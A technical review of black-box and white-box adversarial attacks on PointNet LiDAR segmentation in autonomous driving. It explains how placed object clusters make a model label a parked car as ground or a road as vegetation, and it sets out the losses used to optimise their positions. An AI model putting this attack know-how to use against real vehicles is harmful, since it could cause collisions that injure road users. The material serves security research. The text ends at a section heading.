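# Black-box adversarial attacks on PointNet segmentation of LiDAR scans in autonomous driving

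## LiDAR segmentation and what an attacker may know

Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. A segmentation model then labels each point as, for example, vehicle, ground or vegetation. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, showed that a few ordinary objects near a parked car can make one such model, PointNet, label most of the car's points as ground. They chose the objects' positions using only the model's output on scans they submitted. On recorded scans, this black-box attack relabelled 82% of the targeted vehicle points on average. A white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters and gradients, was only "slightly better".

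### From laser pulses to labelled points

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out laser light and measures what comes back. Most automotive units time the echo of a short pulse. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the range as r = cΔt / 2n, where Δt is the delay, c is the speed of light and n is the refractive index of the air, which is close to 1. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface about 15 metres away. The direction of the beam gives two angles, which together with the range fix a point in space. A spinning unit sweeps its beams through a full circle, and the points from one turn make up the point cloud. Each point also carries an intensity, the strength of the echo.

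The received power falls with the square of the distance, and neighbouring beams spread apart as they travel, so a distant car returns far fewer points than the same car close by. Any solid object that reflects the laser adds points to the scan, so an object that an attacker places in the scene appears as a small group of points, called an adversarial cluster.

A raw point cloud records shapes and distances but no categories. Semantic segmentation assigns a category to each point. One use of these labels is to find obstacles. In version 3.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, a neural network first separates obstacle points from background points, and later stages draw boxes around the obstacles. Points that the network labels as background never reach those stages. Another use is to find where the car can drive. Behley, Garbade and colleagues (2019) point out in *SemanticKITTI* that a car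 needs to tell road from sidewalk and parking area, and that it cannot always rely on a map to do this, because some areas are unmapped and others have changed since they were surveyed. A box describes a car reasonably well but fits a road with a ragged grass edge poorly, so labeling individual points is worthwhile for such surfaces.

LiDAR segmentation is one of many components in a self-driving system. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, lists 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars on its sixth-generation vehicle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that combines all three kinds of input over time. The attacks in this report target a network that uses only a LiDAR scan.

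### Adversarial examples and the two goals

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The standard example is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, formulate the problem as a search within a small distance ε of the original input x₀. A targeted attack searches this region for an input that the model assigns to one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.

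The attack on LiDAR segmentation is targeted, but it fits the textbook description only loosely. The attacker adds objects to the scene without touching the parked car. If X is the original scan and A is the set of added points, the attacker wants the model, given X and A together, to put a chosen wrong label (the target label) on certain points of X (the target points). The attack limits the number and size of the added clusters, with no ε limit on how far anything moves. A passer-by can see the added objects, but they count as adversarial because the passer-by would still see a parked car while the model no longer labels it as one.

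Zhu and colleagues studied two attack goals, vehicle hiding and road surface changing. In vehicle hiding, the target points are on a stationary car and the target label is ground, which could lead to a rear-end collision. In road surface changing, the target points are on the road ahead and the target label is vegetation, which might make the car stop suddenly or swerve. Both attacks depend on the fact that PointNet computes one summary vector from all the points it receives and uses it to label each point, so points added in one place can change labels in another.

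### Levels of access

Papers on attacks differ considerably in how much they assume the attacker knows. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers published over about five years on the security of AI in driving systems, and found that 66.7% of the attacks assumed complete knowledge of the target.

White-box access means knowing the network's architecture and parameters, and therefore its gradients, which give the change in each output when an input point moves slightly. Few companies would hand this over, so a real attacker would have to extract it. Zhu and colleagues suggest reverse engineering a vehicle of the same model, which is plausible. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described how the speakers gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer and could extract code and user data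 from it. They had physical access to the hardware and considerable skill. Autopilot relies on cameras, so the talk is relevant only to how hard extraction is, and an attacker would still have to turn the extracted code and data into a working copy of the network before computing any gradients. An attacker targeting a robotaxi would also have the difficulty of getting hold of one.

An attacker with score-based access cannot look inside the model but can submit inputs and read its score for each class. The black-box attack of Zhu and colleagues requires this kind of access. They say only that the attacker can query the model and get the outputs, but their search minimises a quantity that compares the target label's score with the best score among the other labels at every target point, so final labels would not be enough. NIST's example of such access is a cloud service that returns predictions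 to its customers. A car offers no such service, so the attacker would need the same perception software, a way to feed it altered scans, and a way to read per-point scores, which are normally an intermediate result inside the vehicle's computer. Someone with all of this would probably be close to being able to copy the parameters too. Zhu and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their segmentation tests because they had trained the target models themselves.

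The term "black-box" suggests less access than the attack on PointNet requires. Shen and colleagues class attacks that read confidence scores as gray-box, and reserve "black-box" for attacks that need no access to the vehicle's internals. Only 9.3% of the attacks in their survey met that definition, and the attack on PointNet would not. Both forms of the attack also assume that the attacker can record the scene in advance with a LiDAR similar to the victim's.

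With hard-label access, the attacker sees the model's final labels but not its scores. NIST calls these attacks decision-based. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *3DHacker* that they are worth studying because real 3D applications do not share model details with their users. The attacker still needs to run chosen scans through the target but needs only the labelled cloud in return, which a perception product seems more likely to provide than every score behind it. The search is harder, though, because most small movements of a cluster change no labels, even when the scores would show progress towards the target label.

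An attacker can also use gradients to attack a substitute model, in the hope that the result fools the target too. NIST notes that some methods train the substitute on the target's outputs. Others never query the target and need only computing power, a guess at what kind of network the target uses, and training data, which is easy to get from public datasets. Attacks through a substitute are less reliable, however. Zhu and colleagues cite findings that 3D adversarial examples transfer poorly between models, and they propose a defence that exploits this by having several models vote on each label.

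The most restricted attacker has no details of the model and cannot query it. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) call this the no-box setting in *NoPain*, and their method does not even use a substitute classifier. It fits a map from random noise to the features of known shapes, finds places where the map jumps from one kind of shape to another, and generates new shapes near those jumps. It needs data resembling what the target handles, plus networks that encode and decode that data. They attacked classifiers that give one label to a whole object, which is a different task from changing the labels on part of a street scene by adding things to it.

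Tests on commercial products give some idea of how attacks perform when the attacker's model differs from the victim's. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from the academic literature on commercial traffic-sign systems in production. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested. A likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store signs they have already detected, which the academic models did not do. The study tested signs, not LiDAR scans, so it suggests only that attacks on LiDAR segmentation may also be less effective in practice than published results indicate.

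### Measuring success

In Zhu and colleagues' segmentation tests, the attack success rate is the share of target points that receive the target label. The usual measure of a segmentation model's accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average over all classes of TP / (TP + FP + FN). For each class, TP (true positives) is the number of points correctly given that label, FP (false positives) is the number wrongly given it, and FN (false negatives) is the number of points in the class that got another label.

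An example scan has ten points: five on a car, three on the ground and two on a bush. Before the attack, the model labels all ten correctly, and mIoU is 100%. After it, the model labels four of the five car points as ground, and the other labels stay the same. The attack success rate is four out of five, or 80%. The accuracy scores are as follows.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | Intersection over union |
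|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Ground | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3/7 = 43% |
| Vegetation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 = 100% |

The average is 54%. If the same four points had been labelled vegetation instead, the car would be just as badly mislabelled and mIoU would be similar, at 51%, but the attack success rate would be zero because no point would have received the target label.

One car point in the example is still labelled vehicle. Zhu and colleagues measured a success rate of 97.7% over 70 LiDAR frames as their vehicle approached a parked car with objects placed around it. On a car with 400 points, that rate would leave about nine points without the target label. The car disappeared completely in 54 of the 70 frames (77%), and in the other 16, between five and ten points kept the label vehicle. These leftover points might be enough for a later stage of the system to notice something,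 depending on the software that receives them. Apollo's pipeline, for example, discards obstacle clusters that contain few points.

"Attack success rate" also means different things in different papers, and even within this one. When Zhu and colleagues attack object detectors, which output boxes, they use it for the share of vehicles that the detector misses. In work on classifiers of single objects, it normally means the share of objects that get a wrong class. Success rates from these different settings therefore cannot be compared.

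### Recorded scans and real objects

Most of the numbers come from SemanticKITTI, which Behley and colleagues built by labelling the laser scans in KITTI, an older driving benchmark. A car with a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR recorded the scans around Karlsruhe, Germany, in city traffic, on residential streets, in the countryside and on highways. The dataset has 22 sequences with more than 43,000 scans of roughly 100,000 points each. Annotators used 28 classes and spent over 1,700 hours labelling and checking. The labels for sequences 00 to 10 are public, while those for 11 to 21 are kept on a server that scores submissions. Zhu and colleagues trained on sequences 00 to 09, together with their own scans, and attacked scenes from sequence 10.

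PointNet did badly on SemanticKITTI from the start. In the original tests, which merged the labels into 19 classes, it reached 14.6% mIoU, with 46.3% on cars and 61.6% on road, and the researchers had to cut each scan to 50,000 points to run it. Zhu and colleagues used seven broader classes, an easier task, so 14.6% is not the accuracy of the model they attacked. It is, however, far below the 63.7% that *HiPFuse* (2026), a model built for real-time use, reaches on the SemanticKITTI test set. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) compares ten methods and does not include PointNet.

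An attack on SemanticKITTI is a digital test. Software inserts the adversarial points into a finished scan exactly where the attacker wants them, and the experimenter has to argue separately that a real object would have produced such points. In a physical test, a LiDAR scans real objects in a real place, and the scan includes any errors in position, shape and measurement. Zhu and colleagues did both. For the physical tests, they mounted a LiDAR on an ordinary sedan, drove it towards the scene and ran the segmentation model on the frames it collected. They measured the labels the model produced, not whether a self-driving car would have braked. They used only the black-box attack in these tests, so they compared black-box and white-box attacks only on recorded scans.

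## How PointNet labels points, and why added points change other points' labels

Image networks rely on a fixed grid of pixels, but a point cloud has no grid and its points have no natural order. The same n points can arrive in n! orders, and each point should get the same label in all of them. Most earlier networks avoided this problem by converting the cloud into a 3D grid of small cubes (voxels) or a set of pictures. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) proposed a network that works on the raw points and combines them by taking a maximum, which is the same in any order. Because the maximum combines all the points, an object at the roadside can change the label of a car door several metres away.

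### From points to labels

PointNet first runs the same small network, h, on each point separately. The network takes the point's x, y and z coordinates, plus any extra measurements such as intensity, and outputs a list of K numbers called features. In the standard design, K is 1,024.

PointNet then goes through the features one channel at a time and keeps the largest value that any point has in that channel:

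u = max { h(x₁), h(x₂), …, h(xₙ) }

The result, u, is the global feature, which has K numbers no matter how many points the cloud S contains. To classify a whole object, such as a chair, PointNet passes u through a few more layers, γ, so the full formula is f(S) = γ(u).

Segmentation needs a label for every point, and u is the same for all of them. PointNet therefore attaches a copy of u to each point's own features. Another shared network, φ, turns the combined list into a score for each class:

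scores of point i = φ(own features of point i, u)

The class with the highest score becomes the point's label. Every point in the cloud can influence the label of every other point, but only by changing u.

Qi and colleagues compared taking the maximum with other ways of combining points on ModelNet40, a set of computer models of objects in 40 categories. Taking the maximum gave 87.1% accuracy, averaging gave 83.8%, and a learned weighted sum gave 83.0%. A network that took the points as input in a plain list reached 24.2%, or 45.0% if the list was sorted.

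The full design also includes two alignment networks, meant to bring differently oriented objects into a common position. Each is a small PointNet with its own maximum over all the points. One produces a 3×3 matrix that multiplies every point's coordinates, and the other produces a 64×64 matrix that multiplies every point's features at an intermediate stage. The alignment networks raised accuracy on ModelNet40 to 89.2%. An added point can presumably also affect the rest of the cloud through these networks, since a new maximum inside either one changes the matrix that multiplies every point.

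### Critical points

Each of the K channels takes its maximum from some point, so at most K points determine u. Qi and colleagues call these the critical points. In their plots of everyday objects, the critical points roughly traced the object's skeleton. All the other points could be removed without changing u.

Their theorem covers added points too. Take every position p in space where h(p) is no larger than u in any channel. These positions form a set N_S, and a new point at any of them leaves u as it was. If C_S is the set of critical points, then

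f(T) = f(S) for every cloud T with C_S ⊆ T ⊆ N_S, and C_S has at most K points.

Qi and colleagues offered this to explain why PointNet is robust, and their tests on ModelNet40 fit the explanation. Removing half the points lowered accuracy by 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points. Accuracy stayed above 80% when a fifth of the points were outliers, if the training data also contained outliers.

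This guarantee doesn't cover points outside N_S, however. Such a point exceeds u in at least one channel and replaces the old maximum there, no matter how many other points the cloud contains. If PointNet averaged the features instead, one point added to a cloud of 1,000 would have a weight of about a thousandth. The outlier tests also scattered points at random, but an attacker can search for the positions that change u most usefully for the attack, so PointNet can be robust to noise and still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen points.

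The maximum does limit the attacker in one respect. Leaving the alignment networks aside, added points can raise the entries of u but never lower them. Whatever the parked car contributes to u is still there after the attack, and the attacker has to raise other entries until ground outscores vehicle anyway. (A real object can also remove points, by blocking the laser's path to whatever is behind it.)

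### A toy example

Suppose that K is 2 and the cloud has three points: A and B on a car, and G on the ground. Their features are

h(A) = (0.9, 0.1), h(B) = (0.6, 0.2), h(G) = (0.1, 0.5).

The global feature is u = (0.9, 0.5). The first number comes from A and the second from G, so A and G are the critical points. For a point with own features (a, b), let the scores be

vehicle = 2a + u₁ and ground = 2b + 2u₂.

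Now an object near the car adds a fourth point, Q, with features (0.2, 0.9). This raises the second maximum from 0.5 to 0.9, so u becomes (0.9, 0.9).

| Point | Vehicle score | Ground score before | Ground score after | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | vehicle | vehicle |
| B | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | vehicle | **ground** |
| G | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | ground | ground |

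B's position and own features are unchanged, but its label has flipped. A keeps its label because its own features are stronger evidence for vehicle, and it would flip only if the second entry of u passed 1.25. An added point with features (0.8, 0.4) would have changed nothing, because neither number exceeds the existing maximum.

In the toy example, Q raises every ground score by the same 0.8. In a real PointNet, φ is nonlinear, so one change in u can shift points' scores by different amounts, and the channels don't have such clear meanings. Still, the labels that are easiest to change are probably those of points whose two highest scores were already close. Other objects that share the same u, such as a hedge beside the car, may also change label, even if the attacker isn't targeting them.

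### Blocks of 15 by 15 metres

A street is much larger than the objects and rooms PointNet was designed for. For indoor scans, Qi and colleagues cut each room into blocks of 1 by 1 metre. Zhu and colleagues divided their driving scenes into blocks of 15 by 15 metres, trained and ran PointNet on each block, and joined the results. PointNet therefore computes a separate global feature for each block and none for the whole street.

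An added cluster seems able to change labels only in its own block, because PointNet computes each block's maximum from only the points in that block. This is an inference from the architecture, and Zhu and colleagues do not report testing it. It assumes that the blocks do not overlap and that no information passes between them in another way. Preprocessing could pass such information. In the indoor version, each point's input included its position relative to the whole room, so a point added beyond the edge of the room could in principle change the input for all the others.

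In the tests on recorded scans, the clusters could lie anywhere in a 45 by 45 metre area in front of the LiDAR, equal to nine blocks. If the inference is right, a cluster in most of that area could not change the parked car's labels. A car that lies across the edge of a block has two global features, one for each part, so a cluster that relabels its front may not relabel its rear. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, parked parallel to the grid at a random spot, has about a 38% chance of crossing an edge. Zhu and colleagues added five clusters to each scene, so the attack could have worked even if an edge crossed the car. If the grid is fixed to the LiDAR, the edges move across the parked car as the victim approaches, and the same object could share a block with the car in one frame but not in the next.

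### White-box attacks on related networks

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, fooled PointNet with added points before anyone tried it on street scenes. They attacked the version that classifies whole objects, with full access to its gradients. They took 250 objects from ten classes of ModelNet40, each with 1,024 points, and tried to make PointNet misclassify every object as each of the other nine classes.

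Adding scattered points worked every time and took about 50 to 90 points on average, depending on how the method penalised points for being far from the object. A harder version of the attack could add only one to three compact groups of points, either ball-like clusters or slightly altered miniature aeroplanes.

| Groups added | Success with clusters | Success with miniature aeroplanes | Average width of a cluster |
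|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.6% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.8% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 0.18 |

The widths are relative to an object that fits in a ball of radius 1, so a lone cluster had to be fairly large.

Xiang and colleagues used critical points to choose where to start their clusters of added points. They took the 32 most important critical points from each of eight objects of the target class and started clusters where these points formed the largest bunches. They then used gradients to adjust the clusters' positions and shapes. Starting from critical points makes sense because PointNet keeps only the maximum value in each channel, and a chair's critical points supply the values from which it recognises a chair. Zhu and colleagues later used critical points in their black-box attack too, estimating them from saliency scores, which measure how much each point affects the output.

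Relabelling a parked car is harder in some ways than fooling a classifier. A classifier's output depends on u alone, while in segmentation each car point's own features also make the vehicle label more likely, as with point A in the toy example. Xiang and colleagues also chose the position of every point in a cluster, which nobody could do with an ordinary object and a real LiDAR. They acknowledged that how to produce the scattered points in the real world was an open question.

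Their adversarial examples transferred poorly to other models. A PointNet trained from different starting weights misclassified 48.3% of the three-cluster examples, with any wrong class counted as a success for the attack. PointNet++, a successor that applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods and combines the results in stages, misclassified only 8.9%. An attacker whose substitute model had a different architecture from the target would therefore have had little success with this method.

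Xiang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that PointNet is more robust than ordinary image networks, and they attributed this partly to the maximum. Their evidence was a test on handwritten digits. At one of the stronger attack settings, PointNet still classified 94.1% of the digits correctly, against 75.4% for LeNet, a small image network, on the same black-and-white images. But they had computed the altered digits from LeNet's gradients, so the test is weak evidence of how PointNet would perform against an attack designed for it. Their own attack success rates above suggest that it would perform badly.

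For segmentation, the closest white-box study is *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* by Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021). They attacked PointNet++, ResGCN-28 (which links neighbouring points in a graph) and RandLA-Net (which thins out large clouds by random sampling), but not the original PointNet. They altered the colours or coordinates of existing points and added no new ones.

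On scans of indoor rooms, colour changes cut the share of points that PointNet++ labelled correctly from 82.65% to 7.86%. Random colour noise of about the same size left it at 77.26%, so the choice of changes caused the damage, not their size. Accuracy fell about as far on the other two networks. Xu and colleagues also tried to hide objects, and measured success the same way as Zhu and colleagues. They made PointNet++ label 93.9% of window points as wall but only 17.6% of chair points, and they suspect that complex shapes are harder to relabel.

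They also ran an outdoor test on RandLA-Net, where they got 94.9% of the attacked car points relabelled as low vegetation in one attack and 85.3% as man-made terrain in another. This is the nearest equivalent to the vehicle-hiding attack. However, these attacks change the points' colours, and scans from a LiDAR like the one behind SemanticKITTI contain coordinates and intensity but no colour, so the attack would need a system that combines the scan with camera images. Changing coordinates worked less well. Xu and colleagues say this is because the networks group neighbouring points, so moving a point also changes which points are in its group, which makes the outcome hard to control.

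Their adversarial examples transferred better than those of Xiang and colleagues. PointNet++ labeled 39.0% of points correctly when given examples computed on ResGCN-28. The two studies differ in task, what they changed and how they measured success, so their results do not show how well an attack that adds objects would transfer between segmentation models.

### PointNet's accuracy without an attack

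PointNet segments driving scenes poorly even without an attack. Behley and colleagues tested nine networks on SemanticKITTI, and PointNet had the lowest mIoU at 14.6%, while the best network reached 49.9%. PointNet scored 31.0% on vegetation, 1.3% on bicycles and 0.2% on people. It did better on indoor rooms, where Qi and colleagues had measured 47.7% mIoU with 13 classes and much smaller blocks.

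Behley and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the maximum, which keeps the largest value in each channel but loses the points' relative positions. They also attribute it to the size of the networks, as PointNet had 3 million parameters and their best model had 50 million. PointNet was also slow, taking about half a second per scan, while the LiDAR produces ten scans a second.

Zhu and colleagues used seven merged classes, which would have raised the score, perhaps by a lot. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, merging 19 classes into a different set of seven raised one modern network's score from 65.8% to 87.4%.

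The attack's success rate includes car points that PointNet would have labelled ground even without an attack. When a network often mislabels cars, a fair evaluation compares how often it labels car points as ground with and without the clusters.

### PointNet in driving software, and what has replaced it

Zhu and colleagues justify their choice of PointNet by its use in driving software, citing PointPillars in Autoware, an open-source driving system. PointPillars is a detector, so it outputs boxes rather than point labels. According to MathWorks' *Get Started with PointPillars*, it sorts the cloud into vertical columns and uses PointNets to summarise them. The summaries form an image-like grid, which a 2D convolutional network processes to find the boxes.

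Networks of this kind are widely used. The documentation for *lidar_centerpoint*, an Autoware detection package, describes a network built on PointPillars. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* page names PointPillars as the main detection method in a version of Baidu's software later than 3.0. NVIDIA's *PointPillarNet*, last modified in November 2024, is a PointPillars model that the company describes as ready for commercial use.

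But the PointNet inside PointPillars takes its maximum over one narrow column, while the one that Zhu and colleagues attacked takes it over a block of 225 square metres. In PointPillars, an added point can directly change only the summary of its own column, and it can affect a car some metres away only through the convolutional layers. A driving system's use of PointPillars is therefore weak evidence that the segmentation attack would work there.

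Frustum PointNets, a detector that Xiang and colleagues list among the driving uses of PointNet, is a closer match. It finds an object in a camera image, takes the LiDAR points in the matching wedge of space, and uses a PointNet to pick out the ones that belong to the object. The PointNet takes its maximum over the whole wedge, so a point beside or behind a car can affect how the car's points are labeled. Other researchers have attacked this detector directly.

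The leading segmentation models of 2025 and 2026 have moved away from taking a single maximum over all points. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* sorts them into four families and retrains them under the same conditions. The table shows one model from each family on SemanticKITTI.

| Family | Model | mIoU, 19 classes | Score on vehicles, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
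| Points, with features from local neighbourhoods | WaffleIron | 65.8% | 97.1% |
| Range image, in which each pixel is one laser direction | FRNet | 66.0% | 97.1% |
| Voxels | Minkowski | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Combination of several forms | HARP-NeXt | 65.1% | 96.5% |

On a second driving dataset, nuScenes, the best score was 78.4%, from another point-based network, PTv3. Recent research often uses range images. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (2026) starts from a trained FRNet and adds small modules that adjust to each new scan. *RangeSAM* (2025) reuses SAM2, a large model made for ordinary pictures, and reaches 60.9% mIoU on scans turned into range images.

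These networks mostly compute a point's features from what lies near it, in space or in the image, and widen that area over many layers. An added object can still affect points at some distance, but no single step spreads its effect to all points at once. This is probably one reason Zhu and colleagues had less success against Cylinder3D, a voxel-based network that still appears in the 2026 comparison, than against PointNet.

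Disturbances in the scan can also make the newer networks less accurate. Under simulated crosstalk, where a LiDAR picks up stray laser light from other sensors, WaffleIron's mIoU on SemanticKITTI fell from 65.8% to 22.5%, while Minkowski's fell only from 64.3% to 58.3%. Crosstalk is random and can affect the whole scan, unlike a handful of objects beside a parked car, so a network's score under crosstalk does not predict its resistance to such objects.

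## What the attack optimises: the positions of random clusters

Attackers who use a physical object to fool a LiDAR usually design the object's shape. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, start from a sphere with 162 corner points, place it on a car's roof and adjust the three coordinates of every corner, 486 numbers in all. The attacker must then manufacture the resulting shape accurately. Zhu and colleagues instead search only for places to put objects, which takes three numbers per object, or fifteen for five objects.

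### Random clusters in place of objects

During the search, a cluster of at most 10 random points represents each object, with no two points more than 0.3 metres apart. The software draws a new number of points and a new arrangement at every iteration. Only the position of the cluster's centre carries over to the next, and the search tries to improve that position.

In symbols, let X be the original scan, Oₖ the centre of cluster k, and Sₖ the random arrangement of points around it. The search looks for centres that make the following quantity small:

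average over random S of L(X ∪ {O₁ + S₁, …, O_K + S_K})

Here L is the loss, which is lower when the attack works better, and K is the number of objects, which the attacker fixes in advance. Redrawing the clusters at every iteration approximates the average, which Zhu and colleagues do not write out. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had used the same idea for image classifiers, drawing a new random transformation, such as a change of viewpoint, at each step so that the final example works under many transformations.

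Zhu and colleagues reason that if random clusters at some position fool the model, any object placed there could too. This is plausible for PointNet because nearby points usually get similar features, so a cluster's effect on the global feature should depend mostly on its position. But a low average loss does not mean that every shape works. Their evaluation has the same limit, because they put 100 new random clusters at each final position and reported the average success rate, which could hide shapes that fail. They also do not state how they drew the random shapes, so it is hard to say which real objects the clusters resemble.

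In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, the same group (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021) tested how much shape matters on PIXOR, a network that detects vehicles. The attack hid the target vehicle in 82% of 200 scans, both before and after the random clusters were distorted by 0.1 metres. The same distortion cut the success of a specially shaped rooftop object from 77% to 48%. The comparison is a little unfair, since a distorted random cluster is just another random cluster. Cluster size, and so the number of points, did matter. Success rose as the clusters grew, reaching 94% at 0.5 metres, where each had 25 points.

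### The segmentation loss

The full objective has four parts:

L* = L_seg + αL_sem + βL_occ + η · (gradient penalty)

The constants α, β and η set how much each part counts. L_seg, the segmentation loss, measures how far the target points are from getting the target label. At each target point, it compares the target label's score with the highest score among the other labels:

L_seg = Σₙ max(0, best other score at point n − target score at point n)

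A point that already has the target label adds zero. Any other point adds the difference between its highest label score and its score for the target label. Zhu and colleagues call these scores probabilities in one place, but they also say they take them before the softmax layer (the step that turns scores into probabilities), so the scores can be any size.

If the attack instead maximised the sum of the target label's scores, a more obvious objective, one point with a huge score could make up for many points that keep the old label. The following invented example has three points on a parked car, and "vehicle" is always the strongest label other than "ground". Each cell in the middle columns gives the ground score and then the vehicle score.

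| Placement of the clusters | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Sum of ground scores | L_seg | Points relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 11 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 / 2 | 3.5 / 3 | 2.5 / 3 | 9 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 1.9 / 2 | 2.9 / 3 | 2.9 / 3 | 7.7 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0 |

Placement A has the highest sum of ground scores but relabels only one point. B correctly ranks ahead of A under the segmentation loss, because raising point 1's ground score from 3 to 9 does not improve the loss once the point is already labelled ground.

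The segmentation loss does not count relabelled points either. Placement C has the lowest loss of the three placements but relabels no points. It is promising as a stage in the search, since a small further improvement would flip all three points, but useless as a final answer. Zhu and colleagues say that minimising the loss "can help to maximize" the number of misclassified points. This is about right, but the two goals are guaranteed to agree only when the loss reaches zero and every target point has the target label.

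The formula adapts one that Carlini and Wagner (2016) used against image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They compared seven loss functions and found this one the most effective. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained on, was the worst and needed changes to the image about three times as large.

Their attack also has an optional safety margin, called κ in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks. With a margin, a point keeps adding to the loss until the target label leads by at least κ. Zhu and colleagues' formula has no margin, so a point where ground leads by 0.01 counts the same as one where it leads by 5, although a slightly different cluster could turn the first back into "vehicle". For images, *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) addresses this problem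 by counting a pixel until the model gives it a wrong label with at least 75% probability. Redrawing the clusters probably provides some of the same protection, since a point that only just flips will sometimes flip back under a new cluster and add to the loss again.

Work on image segmentation supports the decision to stop rewarding points that have already flipped. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, summed score differences over all pixels but dropped each pixel once the model misclassified it. Croce and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain that misclassified pixels have the largest gradients under cross-entropy. Unless they are dropped, these pixels dominate each step and can stop the attack from flipping the rest.

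More recent attacks also distinguish between the pixels that have not yet flipped. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each pixel's usual gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and q is a setting. With q = −1, a pixel at p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one at p = 0.1 gets 0.01, so the attack concentrates on pixels that the model is still confident about. No single q was best everywhere, so the attack changes q as it runs. It had the best average rank of the six attacks compared on three image datasets. In Zhu and colleagues' loss, by contrast, reducing the shortfall by 0.1 counts equally at every point that has not flipped, however close that point is to flipping. *TsallisPGD* changes every pixel of an image and accepts any wrong label, so its results do not show how much a different weighting would help an attacker who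 can only move a few clusters.

It is also somewhat unclear which points count as targets. In their overview, Zhu and colleagues include the adversarial clusters among the points that the attack tries to make the model label as ground, but their formal definition includes only the points on the parked car. The difference could matter on the road, because a self-driving car might stop for an added object that the model labels as an obstacle, even if the model labels the parked car behind it as ground.

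### One set of positions for many frames

A self-driving car's software may ignore a mistake that appears in only one scan. The attacker therefore records a series of scans along the routes the victim might take and minimises the total loss over all of them. The same objects must work in every scan, but their coordinates relative to the LiDAR change as the victim moves, so Zhu and colleagues measure each cluster's position from something fixed, such as the back of the parked car.

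Adding up the frames has two consequences that they do not discuss. The total can be low even when the attack fails badly in one frame, provided it does well in the others. The total also gives more weight to frames recorded close to the parked car, because the car has more points there and the formula does not divide by the number of points. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports that a car in the KITTI driving dataset returns 2,040 points on average at 5 to 10 metres and 405 at 15 to 20 metres. If every point had the same shortfall, the nearer frame would count about five times as much.

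### The semantic loss

Zhu and colleagues doubted that optimising the segmentation loss alone would find good positions, given the size of the search space and the number of frames. They added a term that pulls the model's summary of the whole scene towards its summary of a reference scene, which is one the attacker would prefer. Reference scenes for vehicle hiding have no parked car, and those for road surface changing have a lot of vegetation in front of the LiDAR. The attacker can record reference scenes or take them from a public dataset.

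L_sem = minₘ ‖F(X ∪ A) − F(Rₘ)‖

A is the set of added points, Rₘ is the m-th reference scene, and F extracts a list of numerical features from a scan. The bars denote the straight-line distance between two such lists. The minimum keeps only the distance to the closest reference scene, so the search does not have to match any particular one.

In the white-box attack, F is a layer of the target model. Zhu and colleagues do not say which layer, but for PointNet the natural choice is the global feature u. The toy network from the discussion of PointNet illustrates the resulting loss. The scene with the car had u = (0.9, 0.5). Suppose a reference scene without a car has u = (0.2, 0.9), at a distance of √(0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.81. Adding point Q, which changed the car scene's global feature to (0.9, 0.9), reduces the distance to 0.7.

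The remaining loss comes from the parked car's own contribution to the first entry, which added points cannot lower. So if F is the global feature, the semantic loss usually cannot reach zero. Even a perfect match would not guarantee the right labels, because PointNet also uses each point's own features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal attack would match both kinds of features, but they target only the global ones because controlling all of them is too difficult.

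The semantic loss may be most useful when the segmentation loss gives little guidance. Once every target point has flipped, for example, L_seg is zero for many different placements, but L_sem can still steer the search towards those that look more like the reference scene. When Zhu and colleagues tested the attack without the semantic loss, it performed worse. They do not explain how they combine the several global features of a scan divided into blocks. The black-box version has no access to the model's layers, so it compares the positions of the most influential points instead.

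### Keeping the objects visible and within reach

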